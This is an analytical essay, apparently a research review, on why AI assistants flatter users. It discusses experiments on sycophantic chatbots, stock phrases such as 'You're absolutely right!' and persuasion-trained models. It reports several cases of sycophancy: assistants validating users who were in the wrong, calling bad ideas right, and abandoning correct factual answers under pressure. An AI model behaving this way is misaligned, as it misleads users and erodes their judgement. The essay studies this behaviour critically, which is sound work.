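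The three experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either backed the poster or agreed with the community that the poster was wrong. One of these experiments also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of these participants, and as the opposite for the rest.

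The table gives the estimated effect of a reply that sided with the user, in points on scales of about seven points.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
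| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people whose AI had sided with them were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They were also 13% more likely to expect to use the model again for similar questions. In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants whose AI had criticised them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had backed them.

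The most telling evidence on stock praise is indirect and comes from the experiment that varied the model's tone. The published analysis found no significant effect of tone on whether people expected to use the model again. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that a more neutral delivery "made no difference", according to an Associated Press report on ScienceAlert. Tone did have a modest effect on trust in the model's integrity. If a friendly tone does little to make people expect to return, the stock phrases they complain about may also do little to keep them as customers, although a warm tone isn't the same as a compliment.

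Some results suggest that people enjoy validation for its own sake. PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people discussed politics with chatbots. One experiment separated the effect of validation from that of one-sided facts, and validation, rather than the facts, made the conversations enjoyable. But Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement increased trust when it came without flattery. A company that wanted to keep users might do better with an assistant that agreed with them without complimenting them.

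### How much sycophancy people want

Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison model in their live chats to treat the user's conduct as morally unacceptable. Few people would choose such an adviser, and no company is likely to sell one. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Their results show that people prefer a model that backs them to one that condemns them, but a company is choosing between its current model and a somewhat franker one.

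An experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, comes closer to that choice. Lee (2026) describes it in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

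People who talked to the validating chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that explored their thoughts in greater depth. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one. Hall and Hart lean towards thinking that people's wish for validation has shaped the assistants, but the experiment measured only how people reacted to a finished product. Each person had one conversation, on one kind of problem, and feeling that they had learned more doesn't show that they made better decisions.

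If the ordinary model already pleases people as much as a deliberately validating one, a company has little to gain by adding more validation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found the same pattern on different tasks. The study compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no special instructions. In the study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week with one of these versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written.

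Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But when a simulated user kept pressing the versions to change their answers to factual questions, it was by far the most accurate, at 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Participants rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, but with only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small advantage.

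In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann found that making a chatbot more sycophantic made people like it less. Participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, said which way they were leaning, and in some cases then consulted a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument for the user's leaning than one against it. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the difference rose to 59 points. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it for a later decision, although the evidence for that was weaker.

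This experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that users will reward ever more flattery. It doesn't show that they would welcome less, since it included no version less sycophantic than the ordinary one. People may also like advice about investing for different reasons than they like advice about a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best.

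When people can compare assistants directly, many choose the sycophantic one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and then picked one to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it more often said that it understood them best than that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice resembles a customer's choice between rival products, though they made it after only a few minutes' use and paid nothing.

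Opinion outside the laboratory is also divided. Goedecke suspected that the engineers who complained about GPT-4o were not typical and that the average ChatGPT user might love the validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9.5% of the online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy it examined, and positive feelings in about 10%. People who post about a product are not a random sample of its users, so neither figure shows how the average user feels.

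Together, the experiments suggest that people like an assistant more as it moves from critical to mildly sycophantic, and that their liking then levels off or falls as it becomes more sycophantic. If companies had chosen models by how much users liked them, we would expect current assistants to be roughly at that mild level. But training on the ratings of people with ordinary tastes would have produced the same result, even if no company had looked at usage figures.

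Change over time might help separate the explanations. If the more flattering candidate won every release test, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise. This counts against a steady increase in sycophancy, at least for advice on decisions like those they studied. Release tests could still be keeping sycophancy where it is, because companies that had already reached the level users like best would have no reason to go further.

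### From users' preferences to companies' decisions

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt and use their products. Their evidence is what participants expected to do after a single exchange. They had no data on whether anyone came back, or on how any company chose its training signals or releases. Users' preference for sycophancy makes a commercial motive plausible, but it doesn't prove that a company acted on one.

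A company that sells an assistant by flat subscription also has less reason than a video feed to prolong each session. A feed earns money from advertisements, so another hour of viewing brings in more revenue. A subscriber to an assistant pays the same fee however long they talk, while every answer uses computing power that the company pays for, so the most profitable customer renews every month and asks for little. This weakens the claim that companies want long conversations, but it does little to weaken the claim that they want people to come back, because a customer who feels snubbed may cancel. Where a company charges by use or shows advertisements, its incentives are closer to those of a feed.

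The Associated Press reported that no company commented directly on the *Science* paper, though OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. Both companies say they don't optimise their assistants for the time users spend on them. These statements deserve some weight, since employees could contradict them and a false one could bring legal trouble. If true, they rule out training that rewards longer conversations.

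However, outsiders can't tell from these statements of aims what a company does in practice. It could ignore time spent and still choose between models by weekly return visits, renewals or thumbs-up ratings. It could also sincerely want less sycophancy but delay a fix that seemed likely to drive users away. A more informative disclosure would report sycophancy and return visits for each version in a release test and say which one the company chose. Releasing the less sycophantic version despite losing users would be much better evidence of a company's priorities than any statement.

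Some readers objected that flattery can't be a dark pattern if the labs never intended it. Goedecke replied that a broken "unsubscribe" button traps customers whether or not anyone broke it on purpose. That is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't help to identify the cause of the flattery. He also believes that the labs' sycophancy is "largely deliberate", meant to improve benchmark results and retain users, and that claim does depend on intent. Apart from Parakhin's remark, his evidence for it is mainly that the labs have these incentives.

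Those incentives vary by product. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may never find out whether the advice was good, so they may judge it mostly by whether they feel understood. A programmer usually finds out within minutes whether the code runs, and if it fails, reading "You're absolutely right!" is unlikely to keep them subscribed. The commercial explanation is therefore weakest for coding assistants, even though one of them made that phrase notorious.

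## The case that stock phrases are a conversational device

The conversational account claims that models copied phrases such as "You're absolutely right!" from human talk as a convention, without any special reward for using them. It also claims that such a phrase makes the model more likely to follow the user's correction in the rest of the answer. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a copied phrase might have no effect on the words after it.

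### Agreement as the expected reply

Anita Pomerantz, a conversation analyst, studied how people respond to opinions, such as that the weather is lovely. People usually agree at once and in plain words. When they disagree, they tend to do so late, after a pause or a "well", and often after partly agreeing, as in "Yes, but". Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, sums up the finding in the field's term by calling agreement the "preferred" response. The term describes the reply the conversation is set up for, whatever the speaker privately wants. Someone may therefore say "You're right" without trying to please anyone, just as someone who feels terrible may say "Fine, thanks".

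Pomerantz also found an exception for self-criticism, where the expected reply is to disagree. By this rule, "You did what's right for you" is the expected answer to a user who fears they did something wrong.

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness explains why people soften disagreement. Everyone has "face", which includes a wish for others to approve of what they think and want. Contradicting someone threatens that wish, and the theory adds up how serious the threat is:

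seriousness = social distance + the listener's power over the speaker + how much the act imposes in that culture

The more a remark threatens the listener's self-image, the more politely a speaker will usually word it. The methods Brown and Levinson list include exaggerated approval and token agreement before a disagreement. An assistant talks to strangers who give it orders, so social distance and the user's power over it are high in every conversation, even when it is correcting a misplaced comma. A model that had learned these habits from human text would be polite by default.

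Politeness theory is mostly about wording, though, and a polite objection still expresses disagreement. Convention therefore explains stock praise and softened corrections well, but it is a much weaker explanation for an assistant accepting an incorrect sum.

Some theories try to extend the conversational account. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, use pragmatics, the study of language in context, to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Accommodation is the habit of accepting what a speaker takes for granted to keep a conversation going. People limit this habit by being vigilant about what they believe.

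In an online discussion of the phrase "Great question", one participant recalled being coached to use it, along with variants such as "I'm glad you brought that up", when answering an audience. The phrase gives the speaker a moment to think and rewards the person who dared to ask. A model trained on such talk could repeat the phrase even though it doesn't need the pause.

But people rarely write "Great question", and models learn mostly from writing. The same participant raised this difficulty and guessed that the phrase might come from lecture transcripts. A better explanation is probably that an assistant is trained to act as a helper, so it draws more on how helpers talk than on other writing. The people who write examples for supervised fine-tuning may also use the same cheerful register. If this is right, assistants should be compared with help desk staff, and we would need to know how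 often those staff use such phrases.

The kind of conversation can make a large difference. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on topics chosen to bring out sycophancy. The model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt set up a chat between casual friends, 5% when it gave the model no role, and 2% when it asked for an expert's honest assessment. This fits the idea that agreement is part of a conversational style, although asking for a casual friend may amount to asking for agreement. Raters could also have taught the model to behave differently in different settings.

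### Where courtesy ends

If stock phrases are conventions, researchers have to decide when one counts as sycophancy, and they decide differently. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a grading guide that excuses a polite lead-in such as "I understand why you might think that" if the model then corrects the user. But the guide treats "You are right" followed by an explanation of why the user is wrong as often sycophantic, because the explicit agreement misleads. That rule is sensible for someone who reads only the first line, but Pomerantz found that people also agree first and disagree afterwards.

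*FIGS* (2026) makes a related criticism of ELEPHANT, the test of validation and framing in advice. Acknowledging the user's feelings is enough to raise a model's validation score, which counts against it, so the surest way to do well would be to drop all acknowledgement, give orders and challenge the user's premise. The researchers instructed a model to reply this way to 200 requests where some acknowledgement would be natural. It told someone who asked how to "elongate my short fuse" to book therapy or anger-management training if they regularly shouted at, insulted or threatened people. A high validation score may therefore reflect a good deal of ordinary courtesy.

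According to a count quoted in 2026, 940 of 1,100 uses of "great question" (85%) were unwarranted. It is unclear where the count came from, which models it covered, or what standard it used for a great question. It deserves little weight until someone can check those details.

Even a careful count of this kind would need to be compared with the share of all users' questions that are great. Suppose that share is 15%. If 15% of the questions a model praises are great too, the praise carries no information and the model is using a formula. If 40% of the praised questions are great, the model is picking out good ones, though it still praises too many. The 85% figure alone can't distinguish these cases. It also can't distinguish convention from learned approval, because a lecturer who greets every question with the same compliment would do just as badly as a model whose raters liked compliments.

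### Statements and questions

Conversation analysis also suggests that agreement should follow opinions rather than neutral questions, because an opinion invites agreement, while answering "no" to a neutral question doesn't contradict anyone. One programmer noticed this pattern in an assistant. It said no when asked whether watercolours are made from oil, but it replied "You're absolutely right" when told that watercolours are harder to paint with than oils, and again when told the opposite.

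In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested the difference systematically at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model rewrote each question as ten statements with the same content. Some were bare claims, some began "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed the view to "the user". Half the statements affirmed the claim and half denied it.

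GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times. Two AI graders scored the answers from 0 to 3 on each of five traits: excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, alignment with the user's preferences and seeking validation.

Answers to statements scored higher than answers to questions, which scored near zero. The researchers report the difference as 24 percentage points, but its size is less clear than its direction. If they mean 24% of the 15-point scale, the difference is 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1.

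The scoring also accounts for some of the gap. A person who asks "Is al dente pasta preferable?" has stated no view, so the model has little to agree with excessively. Comparing different kinds of statements avoids this problem. Bare claims drew the least sycophancy, "I believe" drew more, and "I am convinced" drew slightly more than that. Views also drew more sycophancy when stated in the first person than when attributed to "the user".

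Both explanations predict these results. On the conversational explanation, contradicting a personal conviction is ruder than contradicting a bare claim. On the approval explanation, people with strong opinions reward agreement more, and someone who only asked a question has no opinion to flatter. Dubois and colleagues tested only assistants that had been through every stage of training, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. *Ask Don't Tell*, the summary published by the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that models infer how committed users are to a view and agree more with the more committed ones, which is compatible with either explanation.

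The grammar of questions can't be the whole explanation. Parikh asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Each model was asked about both options for every decision, so that its own preference cancelled out. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name raised agreement by 24 points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the models. The request was a question in both cases, so the increase came from the stated preference.

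But sounding less sure could draw more agreement from models. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 of 106 models, by an average of 27.3 points. The "maybe" version is easier to accept, because either name might be the better one. Parikh reduced this problem by changing the wording to "I should go with Luna", and the gap was still 20.6 points.

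The "right?" results count against the conversational explanation in particular. In human conversation, adding "right?" to a claim presses the listener to confirm it. Compared with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", it made 35 models significantly less likely to agree and only eight more likely. The models that agreed less were mostly newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 42 points less often, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often. Imitating human conversation is unlikely to teach a model to agree less when asked for confirmation. Parikh suggests that some companies may have added a training step that open models lack, but it can't be identified from the data.

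For a few open models, developers published a copy after each stage of training, so researchers can track how the effect of a stated preference changes between stages. The table gives the size of the effect in percentage points.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +19 | +19 | +42 | +36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −1 | +13 | +18 | +18 |
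| Tulu 3 8B | +2 | +20 | +24 | +24 |

In the two smaller models, most of the effect appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the models learned a convention from example answers. In the largest model, the effect was present at the start and roughly doubled during preference training, which suggests that raters' approval amplified it. This doesn't prove that approval was responsible, because preference training can increase sycophancy even on neutral data.

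*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) also reports a split. Every base model tested deferred to claims in the prompt, but few abandoned an answer when a user merely objected. Convention seems the better explanation of why stating a view draws any agreement, but it doesn't explain why one training recipe doubles the effect or why some companies' newer models resist one form of it.

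### Whether the phrase steers the answer

In 2025, programmers who used coding assistants proposed a more practical purpose for "You're right". An assistant tends to stick to an approach it has already suggested. They argued that it is more likely to do what the user asked if it begins its next answer by agreeing. One compared the phrase to "Ah, I found the problem!", which assistants often write before they have found it.

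The idea rests on how a model writes. It produces one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the probability of each depends on the conversation and on everything already written in the answer:

P(answer) = P(first token | conversation) × P(second token | conversation, first token) × P(third token | conversation, first two tokens) × …

After a model writes "You're right", every later token depends partly on that phrase. In the text that models learn from, people who write "You're right" seldom go on to defend their original position, so the model becomes less likely to defend its own.

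The formula doesn't show how much the likelihood falls. The user's correction is already in the conversation, and the model can use it without first announcing that it agrees. Other programmers made this objection, and one warned that arguments about a model's behaviour based on next-word prediction had often been wrong. Nobody in the discussion had tested the idea. Another participant said that Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's gpt-oss did not use such phrases and readily began replies with "No". If those models follow corrections as well as Claude does, the phrase isn't necessary.

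Steering also explains only some of the stock phrases. Saying "Great question" isn't a way to choose between two approaches, and the user who wrote "Yes please." hadn't corrected anything.

Transcripts alone can't show whether opening with "You're right" makes an assistant more likely to follow a correction. Suppose an assistant follows 90% of corrections when it opens with the phrase and 50% when it doesn't. The phrase may have caused the difference, or the assistant may use it mainly when it was going to accept the correction anyway. In the second case, removing the phrase wouldn't change how many corrections the assistant follows.

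An experiment could separate these possibilities by prefilling, which means writing the first words of a model's answer and letting it continue. The researcher would take conversations in which an assistant has proposed something and the user objects, rightly in half of them and wrongly in the other half. Some answers would begin with "You're right" and others with a neutral opener of the same length, such as "Looking at this again". In a third version, the researcher would delete the phrase and let the model continue without it. Everything else would stay the same, and the researcher would run each version many times.

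| Effect of adding the phrase | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The model follows good corrections more often, but not bad ones | The phrase helps the model to use what the user knows |
| The model follows good and bad corrections more often | The phrase makes the model give in |
| No change in either | The phrase only announces what the model was already going to do |

No published experiment appears to have done this with "You're right" or any other stock phrase. Several have tested neighbouring ideas.

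*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) reports the closest deletion test, which looked for the sentences that commit a model to a user's wrong answer. Duszenko had four small models that write out their reasoning before answering continue 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it, and compared how often they reached the correct answer. In one case, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested a wrong answer to a question about tectonic plates. The model was more likely to give the right answer until it wrote a sentence about the tsunami, after which it was more likely to give the user's answer.

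In one of the models, 87% of the sycophantic answers contained at least one sentence that lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points or more, so a model's own words can evidently lead it to accept a user's mistake. But when Duszenko had an AI sort these sentences, 41% were plausible-sounding false reasoning, and only 6% prioritized the helper's role or validating the user. The test did not isolate stock phrases, and the user was always wrong, so it can't show whether an agreeable opener helps a model accept a good correction.

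A single word can also push a model the other way. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen open models often corrected the user's error but not the same error in their own answer. This "blind spot", measured as the share of accuracy lost when the error was the model's own, averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, while "But" and "However" helped less. These results support both premises of the steering argument, that models tend to persist in their own mistakes and that a short phrase can get them to stop. However, "Wait" invites doubt about what the model has just written, while "You're right" endorses what someone else has said. Every error in the test was also real.

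Part of such an effect may come from any relevant text, whatever phrase introduces it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by adding an unrelated concept to its activations while it wrote. Occasionally the model broke off with words like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. The researchers scored how relevant its later text was under the same disturbance. The score was 8.7 with no text to build on, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage and 54.5 after the model's own correction, so having relevant text to continue accounted for about half of the improvement. A test of "You're right" therefore needs a neutral opener for comparison.

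McKenzie and colleagues also trained a smaller model on examples that contained such self-corrections. It tried to correct itself more often but succeeded in the same share of attempts, so a model can learn the phrases that introduce a correction without getting better at making one.

The most suggestive result for sycophancy comes from Dubois and colleagues, who told the assistant to rewrite the user's statement as a question and then answer it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the assistant to repeat the statement unchanged and respond "without being sycophantic". The opening words differed and so did the rest of the answer, as the steering hypothesis predicts. But the instructions also told the assistant to respond to what it had just written, and this, rather than the opening words, may have caused most of the effect.

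Prefilling has its own difficulties. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that disown words written for them, sometimes by saying something like "that's not me". If a model disowned a planted "You're right", the phrase would seem to have less influence than it does when the model chooses it. Many companies also don't let outsiders prefill their models' answers, so independent researchers would have to rely largely on open models.

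Many current assistants produce hidden reasoning before they answer, which allows another test of the hypothesis. If that reasoning already commits the model to accepting the correction, a visible "You're right" comes too late to steer much, and deleting it should make little difference. Some of the programmers wished that companies would move the phrase into the hidden reasoning, where it could steer the answer without irritating anyone. If it worked just as well there, steering would not explain why users have to see it.

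### Where a phrase comes from and how often it appears

The main reply to the conversational account is that assistants may have learned stock phrases from human conversation, but ratings determined how often they use them. RLHF multiplies existing probabilities, so a phrase that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however much raters would have liked it.

In the earlier example, raters choose the answer with a compliment 55 times out of 100. If the model opens 5% of its answers with the compliment before training, training at β = 10 raises that share to 28%. If it starts at 0.1%, the share rises to only 0.7%. Both the convention and the ratings contribute to the result, and asking which one caused the phrase makes little sense without specifying whether the question is about the phrase's existence or its frequency.

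Another verbal habit developed in much the same way. Models that reason step by step often write "wait" before reconsidering, and many people credited reinforcement learning with teaching them to do so. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through the training of open models. In 18 cases the base model hardly used it, and in 17 of these it was still almost absent after reinforcement learning, even though accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18. The word usually came from training text. In OLMo-3, its frequency rose from at most 0.04 uses per thousand tokens to about 4 when the developers added examples of worked reasoning. One form of reinforcement learning then raised the frequency from about 5 to more than 12. Another form, starting from the same base model, did not multiply its use.

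The parallel supports the division between origin and frequency, but it also weakens the second half of the reply. The training that made "wait" more common rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and did not use raters' preferences. If "You're right" helps coding assistants follow good corrections, training that rewards working code could have made it more common in the same way. A rise in the phrase during reinforcement learning would therefore not be enough to show that raters caused it. We would also need to know what the training rewarded, and whether answers with the phrase scored higher because people liked it or because the work that followed was better.

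## The argument that stock praise is too poor a persuasion tool to be one

Some people think stock praise is too clumsy to be manipulation. Nobody seems to have published the argument for this view in full. Reconstructed from scattered remarks, it runs like this:

1. A system optimised to persuade people, or to keep them as customers, would settle on wording that works.
2. People soon notice a phrase that never changes, make fun of it and stop giving it any weight.
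3. So whatever selected these phrases did not select them for their power to persuade or retain anyone.

A version of the second premise appears in *ai and courtesy* (2025), a blog post about chatbots' manners, which says that excessive praise makes people suspicious because confidence tricksters use it too. But the post also lists courtesy as an aid to persuasion. *Are you an 8/10?* predicts that sycophancy as a business strategy "has natural limits", since many users have already grown tired of social media's tricks. Both remarks are about how praise affects people, and whether they tell us where the phrases came from still needs checking.

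### The complaints about Claude Code

The best evidence for the second premise comes from paying customers. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) recounts the "Yes please" exchange of July 2025, which began when Claude Code asked a user whether to delete a piece of code. The exchange is the first example in the bug report that made the phrase famous. *Bug Report* (pr337h4m) quotes the complaint that the phrase turned up "on a sizeable fraction of responses". The user wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or remove the phrases.

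In August programmers discussed the report on the forum Hacker News, where it collected 773 points, according to the copy of the discussion on frontpage. One of them found Gemini just as gushing and ignored the first paragraph of every reply. On a forum for Cursor, another coding tool, a developer started the thread *How to stop cursor from saying "You're absolutely right"?* because the phrase kept appearing after they had banned it in both written rules and individual requests. Another developer's model had switched to "Right on!" Somebody also built the website *absolutelyright.lol* to count how often Claude Code calls them "absolutely right", with a separate count for a plain "right".

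According to Jadhav, every verbal tic in Claude Code disappears quickly and in the same way. Users notice it, someone files a bug report, a website starts counting its uses, the phrase is printed on a mug, and the next model no longer uses it.

If customers ask a company to remove a phrase, the phrase is probably not why they come back. But irritated customers don't always leave. The website's figures come from its maker's own Claude Code sessions, so that person was still using the product despite the phrase. People who liked the phrase or never noticed it also had no reason to file a bug report. Anthropic seems to have treated it as a joke. A commenter in the August discussion pointed out that the first post from the company's Claude account on X was "You're absolutely right."

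### Whether praise works on people who see through it

One programmer in that discussion said that the first couple of times, the phrase seemed to confirm what they already thought. Then they became suspicious and tried out ideas that were clearly worse. The assistant called those absolutely right too, and the programmer stopped trusting it.

Experiments on flattery mostly cover the first stage, and the results there count against the second premise. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received praise they knew had nothing to do with their work, and the rest received neutral feedback. The people who knew the praise was empty still felt better than the neutral group and thought more highly of the computer and of their own performance, much as the people who believed the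 praise did. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects.

In a later experiment built around a trivia game, flattery improved some players' impressions of the computer, but it also made players more suspicious of its feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions. This is a problem for the first premise, which treats persuading people and keeping them as the same goal. A compliment could help keep users while making them harder to persuade.

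Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied insincere flattery by sellers in 2010. According to HKUST, their university, 55 students in one experiment read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers measured the students' instant and considered reactions to the store, and three days later asked again about their attitudes and whether they would shop there. The students could see that the store wanted their money and, on reflection, rated it lower for that, but their favourable gut reaction persisted. The American Marketing Association's *Even phony flattery helps close deals* adds that this gut reaction influenced what followed more than the considered judgement did.

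People can dismiss a compliment and still be moved by it, so their complaints about praise don't reliably show whether it works. A programmer who rolls their eyes at "You're absolutely right!" might still like the assistant slightly more for it.

The mockery is an even worse guide, since much of it comes from people reading someone else's transcript. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who watched someone else being complimented. Even when the compliment seemed sincere, the onlookers' spontaneous reaction could be unfavourable, because they compared themselves with the person being praised. An assistant's fawning may therefore look more ridiculous to people who see a screenshot of it than it did to the person it was addressed to.

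None of these experiments repeated one phrase dozens of times, though, and the leaflet flattered its readers only once. A programmer who has read "You're absolutely right!" forty times has learned that it also follows bad ideas, so the phrase no longer helps them judge an idea and isn't much of a compliment. The second premise is therefore plausible for heavy users of coding assistants, but much less plausible for someone who asks a chatbot for advice twice a month.

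### What changes people's minds in conversation

Research on AI persuasion gives the argument some better support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued about political questions with 76,977 people in the UK, using one of eight randomly chosen strategies in each conversation. Models told to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points on average, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, both did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

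Flattery was not one of the eight strategies, so we don't know how persuasive it would have been. Still, the most persuasive models made the most claims, true or not, and a stock compliment doesn't make any.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed, in messages of about 50 words, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were, and of how much they had learned, fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it had understood them fell by about 7.

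The AI used fewer of the intensifiers found in stock praise than the human persuaders it defeated. This was true of both maximisers, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and boosters, such as "very". These results suggest that an assistant built to persuade would state more facts and use fewer intensifiers.

Participants in these studies discussed politics in paid surveys, and changing someone's opinion on taxation isn't the same as getting them to renew a subscription. There is less evidence on whether tone keeps people using an assistant, but it points in the same direction. When Cheng and colleagues made an assistant's manner more neutral, people were no less willing to use it again.

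### What a training score can register

The first premise holds when the score measures persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With Meta's open Llama models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.3 points. The number of checkable claims also rose by a little over one per conversation, although the researchers had not designed the reward model to look for them.

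Selecting among drafts had much less effect for leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were so similar. The same limit would apply to stock praise, since no method of selection can remove "Great question" if all 12 drafts open with it.

Ordinary preference training uses a different score. A rater judges answers to one prompt and then moves on to an unrelated one, so the data record which answer the rater preferred, but not how users would react to the same phrase after a month of use. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers open with "You're absolutely right!" and that raters choose the answer with the phrase in 52% of comparisons, everything else being equal. In the reweighting formula given earlier, β multiplies the score. Setting β = 10 applies strong optimisation pressure, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model then has a weight of only 0.1. Training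 multiplies the odds of the phrase by 52/48 (about 1.083) to the tenth power, or about 2.2, which raises its share from 20% to about 36%.

A preference that small would be very hard to notice in any single rater, and users could still strongly dislike the phrase. A preference of 52% corresponds to a score difference of 0.08. If a programmer gets that much pleasure from the phrase the first time and loses 0.02 each time it returns, then about 14 appearances in an afternoon of 40 answers add up to 0.08 − 13 × 0.02 = −0.18. The phrase leaves the programmer worse off overall, but the training data contain only the initial 0.08.

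Raters see many answers in a working day, so they could also get tired of the phrase. If their preference for it fell from 52% to 48% as a result, the same training would cut its share from 20% to 10%. The reply to the first premise therefore depends on raters still slightly preferring the phrase, either because they see it rarely enough or because they don't mind it much. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it.

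The argument is stronger against selection by usage figures, because users in a release test lasting several weeks see the phrase repeatedly. If it annoyed people enough to make them leave, the version without it should win. But such tests compare whole models. Suppose the phrase lowers the share of users who return each week by 0.1 percentage points, while the new model's better code raises it by 2 points. The company then releases the new model because of its usage figures, even though the phrase slightly reduced them.

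The argument weakens the claim that a company, or a training process scored on return visits, arrived at "You're absolutely right!" because those words keep programmers subscribed. It also weakens the idea that the model uses the phrase as a calculated attempt to win people over, at least with users who have visibly stopped believing it. It barely affects the explanation based on raters' approval, which requires only a faint preference in single comparisons, and it doesn't affect the conversational explanation, since people repeat conventions whether or not these persuade anybody. The milder commercial claim, that companies tolerate flattery because removing it might drive users away, also remains plausible, though the short-lived tics Jadhav describes suggest that Anthropic has been willing to drop particular phrases once customers complain.

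The argument also doesn't apply to other kinds of sycophancy. Someone who laughs at the opening compliment may still be persuaded by the next three paragraphs explaining why they were right to quarrel with their sister.

### Flattery by mild criticism

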